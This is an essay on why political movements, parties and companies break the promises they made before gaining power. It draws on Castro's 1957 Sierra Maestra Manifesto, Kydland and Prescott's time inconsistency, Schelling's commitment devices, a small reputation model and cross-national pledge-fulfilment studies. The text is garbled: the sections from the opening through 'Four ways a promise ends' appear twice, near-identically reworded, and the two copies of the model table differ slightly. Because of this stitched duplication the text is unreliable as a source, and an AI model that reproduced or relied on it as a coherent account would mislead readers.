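# Promises made before gaining power: why they are dropped and what makes them last

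## Why a promise made before power is hard to keep

Political parties, revolutionary movements and companies make promises while they need other people's votes, labour or money. Those that succeed then need these people less, and often break their promises. Most of the theory explaining this comes from economics and the study of bargaining, and it applies to both a central bank's inflation target and a guerrilla leader's manifesto.

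In July 1957 Fidel Castro was leading a small rebel force against the dictator Fulgencio Batista from the Sierra Maestra mountains in eastern Cuba. He signed what became known as the Sierra Maestra Manifesto with Raúl Chibás, who led the Ortodoxo party, and Felipe Pazos, a former president of the National Bank. The three men made a "formal promise" that a provisional government would hold general elections within a year for every national, provincial and municipal office, and would hand over power to the winner at once. A Cuban document collection prints the Spanish text alongside *La Carta de México*, an earlier joint declaration by the Federación Estudiantil Universitaria and Movimiento Revolucionario 26 de Julio. The three men could not dictate terms when they made the promise. The New York Times' *Civil Rule Urged by Cuban Rebels* (1957) put Castro's force at about 500 men and repeated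 an army colonel's reported claim that he could destroy it. Batista fell on New Year's Day 1959 and Castro took control, but the promised elections were never held.

Besides elections, Castro had promised a free press, the right of parties to organise, the restoration of Cuba's 1940 constitution, and land for peasants with compensation for the owners. These pledges appear in *A Revolution Betrayed?* (1961), the American journalist Theodore Draper's hostile but careful inventory of what Castro had promised since 1953. In February 1958 Castro added in an American magazine that "foreign investments will always be welcome and secure here". A founding platform is a set of promises like this, which an actor uses to win support before it has control. Gaining power means winning office or control of the state or, for a company, reaching a leading market and technical position that makes it less dependent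 on the people it made promises to.

Draper thought Castro could not possibly have won if he had given Cubans any warning of what he would later do. According to an undated CIA memo, *The Initial Aims of The 26 of July Movement*, Castro publicly admitted as much in December 1961. The memo relies heavily on Draper, and the CIA was not neutral, so this is weak corroboration. Castro may have lied, but a promise of this kind tends to fail even when the person who makes it is honest.

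### The best plan changes once people have acted on it

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Kydland and Prescott explained why a promise made before gaining power is hard to keep, and the committee that gave them the Nobel Prize (2004) treated this as the paper's key insight. The problem, called time inconsistency, is that the best promise to make now is no longer the best one to keep later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

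"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose the best outcome for everyone is that nobody builds houses there and the government spends nothing on dams. The government announces that it will never protect the area. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else. But they can see that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the cost and the government will do it. So they build, and the army engineers then build levees. No one has learned anything new or changed their values, but leaving the plain unprotected was the best policy only while it had no houses.

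The formal version has two periods. People choose how to act in the first period partly by guessing what the government will do in the second. When the second period arrives, those first choices lie in the past, and a government that picks the best policy for the situation in front of it takes them as given. A government planning from the start would also have counted the effect of its later policy on the earlier choices. Kydland and Prescott show that the two calculations agree only in special cases: either the expected later policy has no effect on what people do first, or what people do first makes no difference to the outcome. A founding platform fails on both counts, since its whole purpose is to change what people do before the promiser has power, and what they do decides whether it gets there. (Confusingly, the two economists call the policy of choosing what is best at each date "consistent",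 so in their vocabulary the consistent policy is usually the worse one.)

Kydland and Prescott wrote in a later paper that if a planner solves the problem again after the first period, the solution for the remaining periods no longer matches the original plan, even in a model with no uncertainty.

The second example, patents, is closer to politics. Inventors spend years and money because the state promises them a temporary monopoly. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the efficient policy from then on is to cancel the patent. After a movement wins, its supporters are in the inventor's position. They have already fought, voted or given money, and cannot take it back. Their position is worse than the inventor's, because a state that cancels patents will still need new inventions and has to think about future inventors, while a movement overthrows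 a dictator only once.

The promiser often gains nothing from its freedom to change course. Kydland and Prescott's main worked case is a model in which unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government free to choose each year is tempted to create slightly more inflation than people expect. But people know about the temptation and expect the extra inflation, so the country ends up with higher prices and the same unemployment as before. The government would have done better if something had compelled it to keep prices stable. Kydland and Prescott insist that policymakers in this position are not "stupid or evil"; the problem arises because they choose what is best given the current situation.

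Time inconsistency only partly fits the Cuban case. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that complaints about government are easy to explain when the ruler is a greedy despot or citizens want conflicting things. She adds that Kydland and Prescott's surprising result was to find the problem even in a society of identical households. Castro and the Cuban middle class plainly wanted different things, at least by 1960. So time inconsistency is best thought of as the part of the difficulty that would remain even if everyone's aims were the same, and conflicting aims add to it.

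### Gaining by giving up choices

If supporters can foresee that power will tempt someone to break a promise, the promise alone will not sway them much. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some idea of how those in charge will choose, not an exact prediction. Castro clearly faced such doubts in 1958, because in the same magazine article he defended himself against the charge of plotting to replace a military dictatorship with a revolutionary one. Someone who wants to be believed therefore has a reason to make the promise hard to break.

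Having fewer options can be an advantage, contrary to ordinary intuition, and the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) built much of his account of bargaining on this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. Suppose a house buyer can prove that she will forfeit a large sum to a third party if she pays more than a certain price. She now has fewer choices but a better bargaining position, because the seller can stop hoping that she will go higher. Her forfeit is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible.

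Threats and promises both need this kind of backing, but a promise that works still has to be carried out, whereas a threat that works does not, because the other side gives way. When a founding platform succeeds, keeping its promises therefore becomes a burden just as the promiser becomes more able than ever to break them.

Kydland and Prescott suggested commitment devices for economic policy. They wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see a deviation, and institutions that made the rules slow to change except in emergencies. Congress might, for instance, pass monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. The delay matters because a commitment device is only as strong as the limits on rewriting it. Amendment power is the right to change the text of a promise, together with the procedure for doing so. A promiser who holds it alone can escape a strict promise about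 as easily as a vague one.

The Sierra Maestra Manifesto contained a commitment device. The signatories proposed that Cuba's civic institutions, not the rebels, should choose the provisional president, because these bodies were non-political and their backing would leave him free of party obligations. They also ruled out a military junta. But they could not settle from the mountains who would later have the power to amend the constitution. According to a critical article in Diario de Cuba, Castro replaced the 1940 constitution with a Fundamental Law that abolished Congress, gave its law-making powers to a Council of Ministers which he chaired, and reduced the president to receiving ambassadors and signing what the council passed. Batista had suspended constitutional guarantees but had never replaced the constitution with his own.

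### When keeping a promise pays

A small model of repeated dealings puts these pieces together. Suppose an actor is deciding whether to break a promise today. Breaking it brings a one-time gain, G. With probability q, others catch the breach and punish it, and the actor then pays a penalty, L, and also loses their trust for good. Being trusted is worth V in each later period. The actor counts a benefit one period away at a fraction δ of its present value, so that a δ near 1 means patience. All the future trust together is worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1 − δ). The actor keeps its word if

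G ≤ q(L + δV/(1 − δ)).

The left side is the gain from breaking the promise, and the right side is the expected loss. If δ = 0.9 and V = 1, future trust is worth 9. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a revolution or a company.

| Situation | G | q | L | Expected loss from breaking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before power | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 13.6 | Keeps its word |
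| After power | 30 | 0.4 | 8 | 6.8 | Breaks it |
| After power, much larger penalty | 30 | 0.4 | 66 | 30 | Just keeps it |
| After power, better detection and a larger penalty | 30 | 0.9 | about 24 | 30 | Just keeps it |

Before gaining power, the actor keeps a promise it could gain 10 by breaking, because it stands to lose 13.6. Once it is in power, it could gain 30 and the chance of punishment has halved, so it breaks the promise, even though its patience and regard for its reputation haven't changed. Either the larger gain or the lower chance of punishment would have been enough on its own to make the actor break the promise.

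At q = 0.4, the penalty has to rise from 8 to 66 before the actor behaves as it did at the start, but at q = 0.9 a penalty of about 24 is enough. Better detection can therefore partly replace harsh punishment, which helps because supporters rarely have harsh punishments available against whoever runs the country. Detection is not enough by itself, because even certain punishment (q = 1) with the original penalty of 8 produces an expected loss of only 17, well short of 30.

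Patience also matters. If δ drops to 0.5, perhaps because the leaders expect their enemies to overthrow them soon, future trust is worth 1 instead of 9, and the actor breaks its word even with the pre-power numbers. The example also holds V fixed, but an actor that has gained power may have less use for other people's trust, which would shrink the right-hand side further.

The term q, the chance of being caught and punished, is the easiest to misread, because an actor can lower it without hiding anything, by weakening whoever would do the punishing. Draper describes something close to this. He writes that within two years the government controlled the press and Castro had let his own 26th of July Movement become an empty shell. Hubert Matos, a major in the rebel army who protested against favouritism towards Communists, received a 20-year sentence. David Salvador, the movement's leading trade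 unionist, went to prison after trying to leave the country in a small boat. These people had believed in the original platform and had the standing to demand it. Draper gives essentially the same explanation, that Castro pushed them aside because they had expected a different revolution.

The model leaves out people who keep promises because they promised, and movements whose members quarrel over what they owe. Its most doubtful assumption is that everyone can tell when someone has broken a promise.

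### Four ways a promise ends

In an open breach, the promiser acts against the promise without changing its wording. In an announced amendment, the promiser says that it is changing the promise and states the new terms. In a reinterpretation, the promiser keeps the wording but gives it a new meaning that its conduct satisfies. In a silent revision, the publisher makes a material change to a published commitment but does not identify that change in its own account of the revision. For example, a party might remove a deadline when it reissues its programme and list only the other changes in the foreword.

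Fidel Castro abandoned his promise of elections in Cuba in stages. He was still making the promise in February 1959, according to The Week's *In 1959, Fidel Castro promised 'free elections' within a year*. On 9 April he publicly amended it, postponing the elections in a speech that gave Cuba the slogan "revolution first, elections later", which is also the title of an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. By the turn of 1961, Draper counted three stages, in which Castro had promised elections, then called them not immediately feasible, then ridiculed them.

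The last stage is easiest to see in a speech by Castro (1961), in *May Day Celebration (1961)*. He told the crowd that the revolution had "no time to waste in such foolishness", which was an open breach of his promise, or close to one. But he also reinterpreted the promise, saying that a revolution expressing the people's will "is an election everyday, not every four years", and that it had replaced sham democracy with direct government by the people. By this reasoning he had not cancelled the elections, because Cubans voted by turning up. He then amended the promise by dismissing the 1940 constitution as outdated and announcing that a socialist one would replace it. Listeners could choose whichever of the three accounts they found easiest to accept.

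Which of the four the promiser chooses affects q. Everyone notices an open breach or an announced amendment, but the promiser gives a reason for an amendment, and some people who might have punished a breach will accept it. Reinterpretation leads to an argument about what the words mean. Silent revision may go unnoticed, but if someone later compares the two texts, the promiser can lose more trust than the change itself would have lost them.

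Some changes to a promise are right, because a promise that could never change would eventually oblige someone to do harm. Even Kydland and Prescott, who argued for rules, made an exception for emergencies. But outsiders see the same evidence whether a change is justified or a breach: an old text, new conduct that suits the promiser, and an explanation. Honest and dishonest promisers can give the same explanation. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know what the promiser would have done if the stated reason had never arisen, which they cannot observe.

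Castro's explanation had some substance. He argued that politicians had bought votes in the old elections and that poor Cubans had traded their ballots for work. Congress, full of landowners, had left the constitution's limits on large estates unenforced for 19 years. American-backed exiles had invaded two weeks before he spoke. In *Cuban Democracy in the Speeches of Fidel Castro, 1959–1976*, Medel (2019), a sympathetic scholar, reads the speeches as developing a conception of democracy that was a legitimate alternative to the American one. Draper answered that consent has to be renewed to count as consent. He cited observers who put Castro's support at 90 per cent or more in January 1959 and 75 per cent a year later, and claims that it had since fallen to half or less. Those later figures could only be guesses in a country without elections.

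A change of course is easier to justify when the reason for it is new. The invasion came two years after Castro postponed the elections, so it cannot explain the postponement. He also already knew that the old system was corrupt, since in 1958 he had offered "truly honest" elections as the cure. On this evidence, the case for a justified change looks weak to me for the elections and somewhat stronger for the constitution's land provisions, which had demonstrably gone unenforced.

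## Why a promise made before power is hard to keep

Political parties, revolutionary movements and companies make promises when they need other people's votes, labour or money. Those that succeed then need these people less, and often don't keep their promises. Most of the theory that explains this comes from economics and the study of bargaining, and it applies to both a government's inflation policy and a guerrilla leader's manifesto.

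In July 1957 Fidel Castro was leading a small rebel force against the dictator Fulgencio Batista from the Sierra Maestra, a mountain range in eastern Cuba. He signed the Sierra Maestra Manifesto with Raúl Chibás, who led the Ortodoxo party, and Felipe Pazos, a former president of the National Bank. They made a "formal promise" that a provisional government would hold general elections for every national, provincial and municipal office within a year and hand over power to the winner at once. A Cuban document collection prints the Spanish text alongside *La Carta de México*, an earlier joint declaration by the Federación Estudiantil Universitaria and Movimiento Revolucionario 26 de Julio. The three men were in no position to dictate terms when they made the promise. The New York Times' *Civil Rule Urged by Cuban Rebels* (1957) put Castro's force at about 500 men and included an army colonel's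 reported claim that he could destroy it. Castro took control after Batista fell on New Year's Day 1959, but he never held the promised elections.

Castro had promised more than elections. In *A Revolution Betrayed?*, the American journalist Theodore Draper (1961), a critic of Castro, listed his pledges since 1953, with dates and quotations. They included a free press, the right of parties to organise, the restoration of Cuba's 1940 constitution, and land for peasants with compensation for the owners. In an American magazine in February 1958, Castro added that "foreign investments will always be welcome and secure here". A founding platform is a set of promises like these, which an actor uses to win support before it has control. Gaining power means winning office or control of the state. For a company, it means reaching a leading market and technical position that makes it less dependent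 on the people it made promises to.

Draper thought it unthinkable that Castro could have won if he had given Cubans any warning of what he would later do. According to *The Initial Aims of The 26 of July Movement*, an undated CIA memo, Castro publicly admitted this in December 1961. The memo is weak corroboration, because it relies heavily on Draper and the CIA was hardly neutral. Castro may have lied, but promises of this kind tend to fail even when the person making them is honest, which is harder to explain.

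### The best plan changes once people have acted on it

A promise made before gaining power is hard to keep because the best promise to make at first is no longer the best one to keep later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explained this problem, called time inconsistency, and the committee that gave the two economists the Nobel Prize in 2004 treated it as the paper's key insight.

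"Rules Rather than Discretion" illustrates the problem with a flood plain. Suppose the best outcome for everyone is that nobody builds houses there and the government spends nothing on dams. The government therefore announces that it will never protect the area. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else. But they can see that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the cost, and the government will do it. So they build houses, and army engineers build levees. The government breaks its promise even though no one has learned anything new or changed their values.

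The formal version has two periods. People choose how to act in the first period partly by guessing what the government will do in the second. When the second period arrives, those first choices lie in the past, and a government that picks the best policy for the situation in front of it takes them as given. A government planning from the start would also have counted the effect of its later policy on the earlier choices. Kydland and Prescott show that the two calculations agree only in special cases: either the expected later policy has no effect on what people do first, or what people do first makes no difference to the outcome. Neither holds for a founding platform. Its whole purpose is to change what people do before the promiser has power, and what they do decides whether the promiser gets there. (Confusingly, the two economists call the policy of choosing what is best at each date "consistent",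 so in their vocabulary the consistent policy is usually the worse one.)

Kydland and Prescott wrote in a later paper that, even in a model with no uncertainty, solving the planning problem again after the first period gives a different plan for the remaining periods than the original one.

Another of their examples, patents, is closer to politics. Inventors spend years and money because the state promises them a temporary monopoly. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the efficient policy from then on is to cancel the patent. Supporters of a movement are in the inventor's position after the victory, because they have already fought, voted or paid and cannot take it back. Their position is worse in one way, because the state has a reason to keep its promise to inventors if it wants new inventions next year, while a movement that has overthrown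 a dictator doesn't need its supporters to do it again.

The freedom to change course often doesn't benefit even the promiser. Kydland and Prescott's main worked case is a model in which unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government free to choose each year is tempted to create a little surprise inflation. But people know about the temptation and expect the inflation, so the country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment as before. The government would have done better if something had forced it to keep prices stable. The two economists insist that the trouble comes from policymakers choosing what is best given the current situation, not from their being "stupid or evil".

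Time inconsistency only partly explains the Cuban case. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that complaints about government are easy to explain when the ruler is a greedy despot or citizens want conflicting things, and that Kydland and Prescott's surprising result was to find the problem even in a society of identical households. Castro and the Cuban middle class plainly wanted different things, at least by 1960, so their conflicting aims added to a difficulty that would have existed even if everyone's aims had been the same.

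### Gaining by giving up choices

If supporters expect a leader to be tempted to break a promise, the promise alone will not persuade them much. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some idea of how those in charge will choose, not that they predict the future exactly. Castro clearly faced such doubts, because in the same 1958 magazine article he defended himself against the charge of plotting to replace a military dictatorship with a revolutionary one. A leader who wants to be believed therefore has a reason to make the promise hard to break.

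The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a bargainer can gain by limiting his own choices, even though people usually assume that more options are better. For example, a house buyer might prove to the seller that she will forfeit a large sum to a third party if she pays more than a certain price. This limits her choices but strengthens her bargaining position, because the seller can no longer hope that she will go higher. Her forfeit is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that adds a penalty for breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible.

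Threats and promises both need this kind of backing, but a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, because the other side gives way. When a promise works, the promiser has to give something up to keep it. This is awkward for a founding platform, because its success obliges the promiser to make that sacrifice just when they are more able than ever to refuse.

Kydland and Prescott suggested commitment devices for economic policy, namely rules simple enough that anyone could see a deviation and institutions that would make those rules slow to change except in emergencies. Congress might, for instance, pass monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. The delay matters because a commitment device is no stronger than the safeguards on rewriting it. Amendment power is the right to change the text of a promise, together with the procedure for doing so. A promiser who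 holds it alone can escape a strict promise about as easily as a vague one.

The Sierra Maestra Manifesto did contain a kind of commitment device. The signatories proposed that Cuba's civic institutions choose the provisional president, because these bodies were non-political and their support would leave him free of obligations to any party. They also ruled out a military junta. But they did not settle who would have the power to amend the constitution afterwards. According to a critical article in Diario de Cuba, Castro replaced the 1940 constitution with a Fundamental Law that abolished Congress and gave its legislative powers to a Council of Ministers, which he chaired as premier. The president was left to receive ambassadors and sign what the premier passed. Batista had suspended constitutional guarantees but had never replaced the constitution with his own.

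### When keeping a promise pays

A small model of repeated dealings puts these pieces together. Suppose an actor is deciding whether to break a promise today. Breaking it brings a one-time gain, G. With probability q, others catch the breach and punish it, and the actor then pays a penalty, L, and also loses their trust for good. Being trusted is worth V in each later period. The actor values a benefit one period away at a fraction δ of the same benefit today, so a δ near 1 means patience. All the future trust together is worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1 − δ). The actor keeps its word if

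G ≤ q(L + δV/(1 − δ)).

The left side is what it gains by breaking the promise, and the right side is what it can expect to lose. If δ = 0.9 and V = 1, future trust is worth 9. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a revolution or a company.

| Situation | G | q | L | Expected loss from breaking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before power | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 13.6 | Keeps its word |
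| After power | 30 | 0.4 | 8 | 6.8 | Breaks it |
| After power, much larger penalty | 30 | 0.4 | 66 | 30 | Just keeps it |
| After power, better detection and a larger penalty | 30 | 0.9 | about 24 | about 30 | Just keeps it |

Before gaining power, the actor keeps its promise because it would gain 10 by breaking it but stands to lose 13.6. After gaining power, it breaks the promise, though its patience and regard for its reputation haven't changed, because the gain has tripled to 30 and the chance of punishment has halved. Either change alone would have been enough to make it break the promise.

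At q = 0.4, the penalty has to rise from 8 to 66 before the actor keeps its word again, but at q = 0.9 about 24 is enough. Good detection can therefore substitute for harsh punishment, which helps because supporters rarely have harsh punishments available against whoever now runs the country. But detection alone is not enough here, because even with certain punishment (q = 1), the original penalty of 8 gives an expected loss of only 17, well short of 30.

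Patience also matters. If δ drops to 0.5, perhaps because the leaders expect their enemies to overthrow them soon, future trust is worth 1 instead of 9, and the actor breaks its word even with the pre-power numbers. The example also holds V fixed, but an actor that has gained power may have less use for other people's trust. That would shrink the right-hand side further and weaken the reason to keep the promise.

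The term q is the chance of being caught and punished, so an actor can lower it without hiding anything, by weakening whoever would do the punishing. Draper describes something close to this under Castro. Within two years the government controlled the press, and Castro had let his own 26th of July Movement wither. Hubert Matos, a major in the rebel army who protested against favouritism towards Communists, received a 20-year sentence. David Salvador, the movement's leading trade unionist, went to prison after trying to leave the country in a small boat. Both men had believed in the original platform and had the standing to demand it. According to Draper, Castro pushed such people aside because they had expected a different revolution.

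The model leaves out people who keep promises because they promised, and movements whose members argue over what they owe. It also assumes that everyone can agree on what counts as breaking a promise, though in practice they often can't.

### Four ways a promise ends

In an open breach, the promiser acts against a promise that still stands as written. In an announced amendment, the promiser says that it is changing the promise and states the new terms. In a reinterpretation, the promiser keeps the words but gives them a new meaning that its conduct satisfies. In a silent revision, the promiser makes a material change to a published commitment but does not identify that change in its own account of the revision. For example, a party might reissue its programme with a deadline removed and list only the other changes in the foreword.

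Castro dropped his promise of elections in Cuba in stages. He was still making it in February 1959, according to The Week's *In 1959, Fidel Castro promised 'free elections' within a year*. On 9 April he openly amended the promise, postponing the elections in a speech whose slogan is the title of *Revolution first, elections later* on Kris Yotam's wiki. By early 1961 Draper counted three stages: Castro had promised elections, then said they were not immediately feasible, then ridiculed them.

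In *May Day Celebration (1961)*, Castro ridiculed the elections he had promised, telling the crowd that the revolution had "no time to waste in such foolishness". This openly broke the promise, or came close to it. But he also reinterpreted the promise by saying that a revolution expressing the people's will "is an election everyday, not every four years", and that it had replaced sham democracy with direct government by the people. By that account, he had not cancelled elections, because Cubans voted by turning up. He also dismissed the 1940 constitution as outdated and called for a socialist one, which amended the promise. Listeners could accept whichever of these three positions they found easiest.

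The way a promise ends affects how likely the promiser is to be noticed and punished. Everyone notices an open breach or an announced amendment, but the promiser gives a reason for an amendment, and some people who might have punished a breach will accept it. If the promiser reinterprets the promise, the dispute becomes one about what its words mean. A silent revision may go unnoticed, but if someone later compares the two texts, it can damage trust more than an honest announcement would have.

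Some changes to a promise are justified, since a promise that could never change would eventually oblige someone to do harm. Even Kydland and Prescott, who argued for rules, made an exception for emergencies. But outsiders can see the same evidence whether a change is justified or a breach. In both cases they have an old text, new conduct that suits the promiser, and an explanation that an honest or a dishonest promiser could give. They can't tell which it is because they can't observe what the promiser would have done if the stated reason had never arisen.

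Castro's explanation had substance. He argued that politicians had bought votes in the old elections and that poor Cubans had traded their ballots for work. A congress controlled by the rich had not enforced the constitution's limit on landholdings for 19 years. Exiles with American backing had invaded two weeks before he spoke. Medel (2019) reads Castro more sympathetically in *Cuban Democracy in the Speeches of Fidel Castro, 1959–1976*, arguing that he developed a conception of democracy as a legitimate alternative to the American one. Draper had already answered, before the invasion, that voters must be able to withdraw or renew their consent. Most observers, he wrote, put Castro's support at 90 per cent or more in January 1959 and at 75 per cent a year later, and some claimed that it had since fallen to half or less. These figures are estimates, and Castro had called off the elections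 that would have tested them.

One check is to ask whether the reason was new. The invasion came two years after Castro postponed the elections, so it cannot explain the postponement. He also already knew about the corruption of the old system, since in 1958 he had offered "truly honest" elections as the cure for it. The case for a justified change therefore looks weak. In general, though, the check is far from decisive, because a known difficulty can turn out to be worse than expected, and a promiser who wants an excuse can usually find some event that really is new. This doubt protects the promiser, because supporters who would punish a breach hesitate to punish what might be good judgement.

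Five kinds of constraint can shift the balance back towards keeping the promise. Publishing the promise in writing raises q because outsiders can check conduct against the text. AI developers do this in their safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Dependence on outside money keeps V and L from falling sharply, because funders can withhold something the promiser still needs after it has won. Rules inside the organisation, like a constitution in a state, can take the power to amend away from the people who would gain by using it. Law allows a court to impose L on a promiser that no longer fears its supporters. Inspection raises q by letting others look for themselves. It also makes possible the conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if a stated condition holds, such as rivals doing the same,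 so a promiser that keeps its word need not lose to a competitor that made no promise.

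## How often winners keep their platforms

Winners have reasons to break their promises, but theory alone doesn't show how often they do. The best evidence comes from elections, because parties publish manifestos beforehand and governments then pass laws and budgets that can be compared with them.

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017), the largest comparison of promises with results, contradicts the common belief that politicians don't try to keep their promises. It cites an international survey in which more respondents disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises in 31 of 33 countries. Voters can be badly wrong about particular governments too. In Germany, the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018) reported that the governing parties had fully or partly kept almost 80 per cent of the 188 promises in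 their 2013 coalition agreement, while fewer than 13 per cent of voters believed they had kept even "a large part". This is a fairly easy test, though, because parties write a coalition agreement after the election, when they already know their partners.

### Counting pledges

Thomson and colleagues studied over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries: the United States, Canada, Bulgaria and nine in Western Europe. The detailed figures in the accepted manuscript of their article cover a slightly smaller set of 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns.

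A statement counted as a pledge if it committed the party to one specific action or outcome and researchers could check whether it had happened. "We support" was firm enough if the party backed a measure unequivocally, but "we support fair treatment for all" counted as rhetoric because no evidence could settle whether a government had delivered it. Deciding what is a pledge takes some judgement. Nine researchers separately marked up part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto and found 99 pledges between them, with average agreement between pairs of 74 per cent.

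Country specialists then searched laws, ministerial decrees, budgets and other sources, and rated each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. In a test on 40 pledges, pairs of researchers gave the same rating 93 per cent of the time on average. But they all worked from evidence that the country specialist had collected, so the test did not check whether two researchers would have collected the same evidence.

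Parties that went on to govern fulfilled 59 per cent of their pledges at least partly. The figures from Thomson and colleagues vary widely.

| Governing parties | Pledges | At least partly fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 countries | 8,547 | 59% |
| UK, five single-party majority governments | 575 | 86% |
| Sweden, single-party minority governments | 129 | 87% |
| Sweden, majority coalition | 135 | 68% |
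| All countries, pledges to keep things as they are | 755 | 89% |

Presidents' parties in the United States at least partly fulfilled just over 60 per cent of their pledges. Rates were also high in Canada, Portugal and Spain, lower in Germany and the Netherlands, and lowest in Ireland, Bulgaria, Austria and Italy. Rates differ even more between individual parties. *Retrospective pledge voting* (Matthieß 2020) reports that the British Conservatives kept over 90 per cent of their pledges between 1987 and 1992, while the Austrian Freedom Party kept 24 per cent in the coalition it joined after the 1999 election.

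These figures combine full and partial fulfilment. Researchers rated the two separately in ten of the countries, but in Italy and Spain they recorded only whether a pledge was at least partly fulfilled. The main comparison therefore uses that lower standard for every country. According to the magazine Policy Options, Canadian governments since 1993 have on average kept 70 per cent of their promises at least partly and 56 per cent fully. Justin Trudeau's government of 2021 to 2025 fully kept 44 per cent of its 354 promises, partly kept 32 per cent and broke 24 per cent, so it beat the average by the looser standard but fell well short of it by the stricter one. If the Canadian ratio of full to partial fulfilment held in all 12 countries, governing parties would have fully kept a little under half of their pledges. This is a rough guess, because the ratio varies a lot. In Germany, Sustainable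 Governance Indicators' *To what extent can the government achieve its own policy objectives?* puts full implementation of the 294 projects in the 2018 coalition agreement at 73 per cent and partial implementation at 5 per cent.

The result also depends on when the promises are counted. Université Laval's *Carney Polimeter* (2026) tracks the 440 promises that Mark Carney's Liberals made before the Canadian election of 2025. A year after the election, the government had fully kept 28, partly kept 14 and broken 12. The other 386 were in progress or pending, so critics could point to how few promises Carney had kept and supporters to how few he had broken.

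The leaders of the comparative project later edited *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Naurin, Royed and Thomson, 2019), which has a chapter on each of the 12 countries. They conclude that parties in government mostly do not break their promises. The book comes from the same project as the 2017 article and uses the same approach, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Sharing power

A veto player is a person or body whose consent a government needs to change policy. Coalition partners are close to being veto players, and Thomson and colleagues expected them to hinder each other's promises. The researchers tested this on pledges to change something, allowing for economic growth, how long the government lasted and other differences.

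The odds that a party kept a pledge were about 66 per cent lower in a majority coalition than in a single-party majority government, and 72 per cent lower in a minority coalition. (The manuscript's text gives 76 per cent for majority coalitions, but its odds ratio of 0.34 implies 66 per cent.) The chance of keeping a pledge falls by a smaller percentage than the odds. If a party governing alone had an 80 per cent chance, its odds would be 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 66 per cent gives 1.36 to 1, which is a 58 per cent chance.

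Single-party governments without a majority in parliament kept their pledges at least as often as those with one. Most of the minority governments were formed by large parties near the political centre, so opponents would have found it hard to unite against them.

Holding the chief executive's post, usually prime minister, raised a party's odds of keeping a pledge by 85 per cent across all governments and by 59 per cent among coalitions alone. The odds nearly doubled if a coalition partner had made a similar pledge. Controlling the relevant ministry made no detectable difference, which is surprising because parties bargain hard over ministries.

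The difference between coalitions and single-party governments was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only governments within the same country and also allowed for who held the top post. Parties in coalitions may do worse at keeping promises largely because most of them don't hold the prime minister's post. There may also be too few governments per country to detect a difference.

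Many winners in the sample were already in office when they made their promises, so the most relevant result for founding platforms is the one for parties that had never governed. Their odds of keeping a pledge were about half those of incumbents, and about a third in single-party governments. In coalitions alone, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Thomson and colleagues had predicted the gap, reasoning that parties that don't expect to govern are freer to promise things that are hard to do. Power may also have changed the newcomers' incentives.

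### What the counts miss

A pledge count gives every promise the same weight, so Castro's promise of elections would count no more than a promise to repair a road. This can make a government's record look better than it is. In *Tories failed on half their 2017 manifesto pledges, researchers find*, The New World reported that the British Conservatives had kept only 48 per cent of their 2017 promises, and mostly the ones that mattered less to voters. The counts still have value, because the fulfilled pledges in the comparative data include major ones, such as Ronald Reagan's tax cuts and the British Conservatives' privatisations.

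Parties clearly don't raise their scores by making only easy promises, although the data can't rule out that they avoid many of the hardest ones. Thomson and colleagues argue that if parties matched their promises to the obstacles they expected, they would promise less when they expected to share power or when the economy was weak, and would keep about the same proportion whatever the conditions. In fact, they keep a smaller proportion in both situations. Parties also make some promises that are almost hopeless, like the Republican Party's regular pledge of a constitutional amendment banning abortion. *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* suggests that over-promising is part of the reason provincial parties in Quebec keep fewer pledges than federal ones.

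Keeping a promise to preserve the status quo also counts as success, even if it requires no action. Governing parties made 755 such promises and at least partly kept 671 of them, or 89 per cent. Excluding them lowers the overall rate only slightly, from 59 to 56 per cent. Their high success rate offers little reassurance about promises of restraint in general, because giving up power or profit on a promised date may take far more willpower than leaving a popular pension scheme as it is.

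A fulfilled pledge also doesn't prove that the party that made it did anything special to fulfil it. In Germany, 45 per cent of the pledges made by parties that ended up in opposition were at least partly fulfilled. Governing parties had sometimes made similar promises, and some measures were uncontroversial enough for any government to adopt.

The counts leave out vague promises because nobody can test them. Thomson and Schneider (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, report that mainstream parties in highly globalised economies write noticeably vaguer programmes, and that breaking a vague pledge loses a politician less support than breaking a precise one. A party could therefore keep the same share of its testable pledges while making fewer of them.

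### Presidents who ran against market reforms

In Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s, several presidents reversed the central promise of their campaigns. Stokes (2001), in *Mandates and Democracy*, studied this by placing each winning campaign and the new government's early policies on a scale from state protection to market competition. This measured the general direction of economic policy, whereas a count of pledges would have given one large reversal little weight. In many cases the two positions matched, but a large group of presidents had campaigned for protection and then governed for the market.

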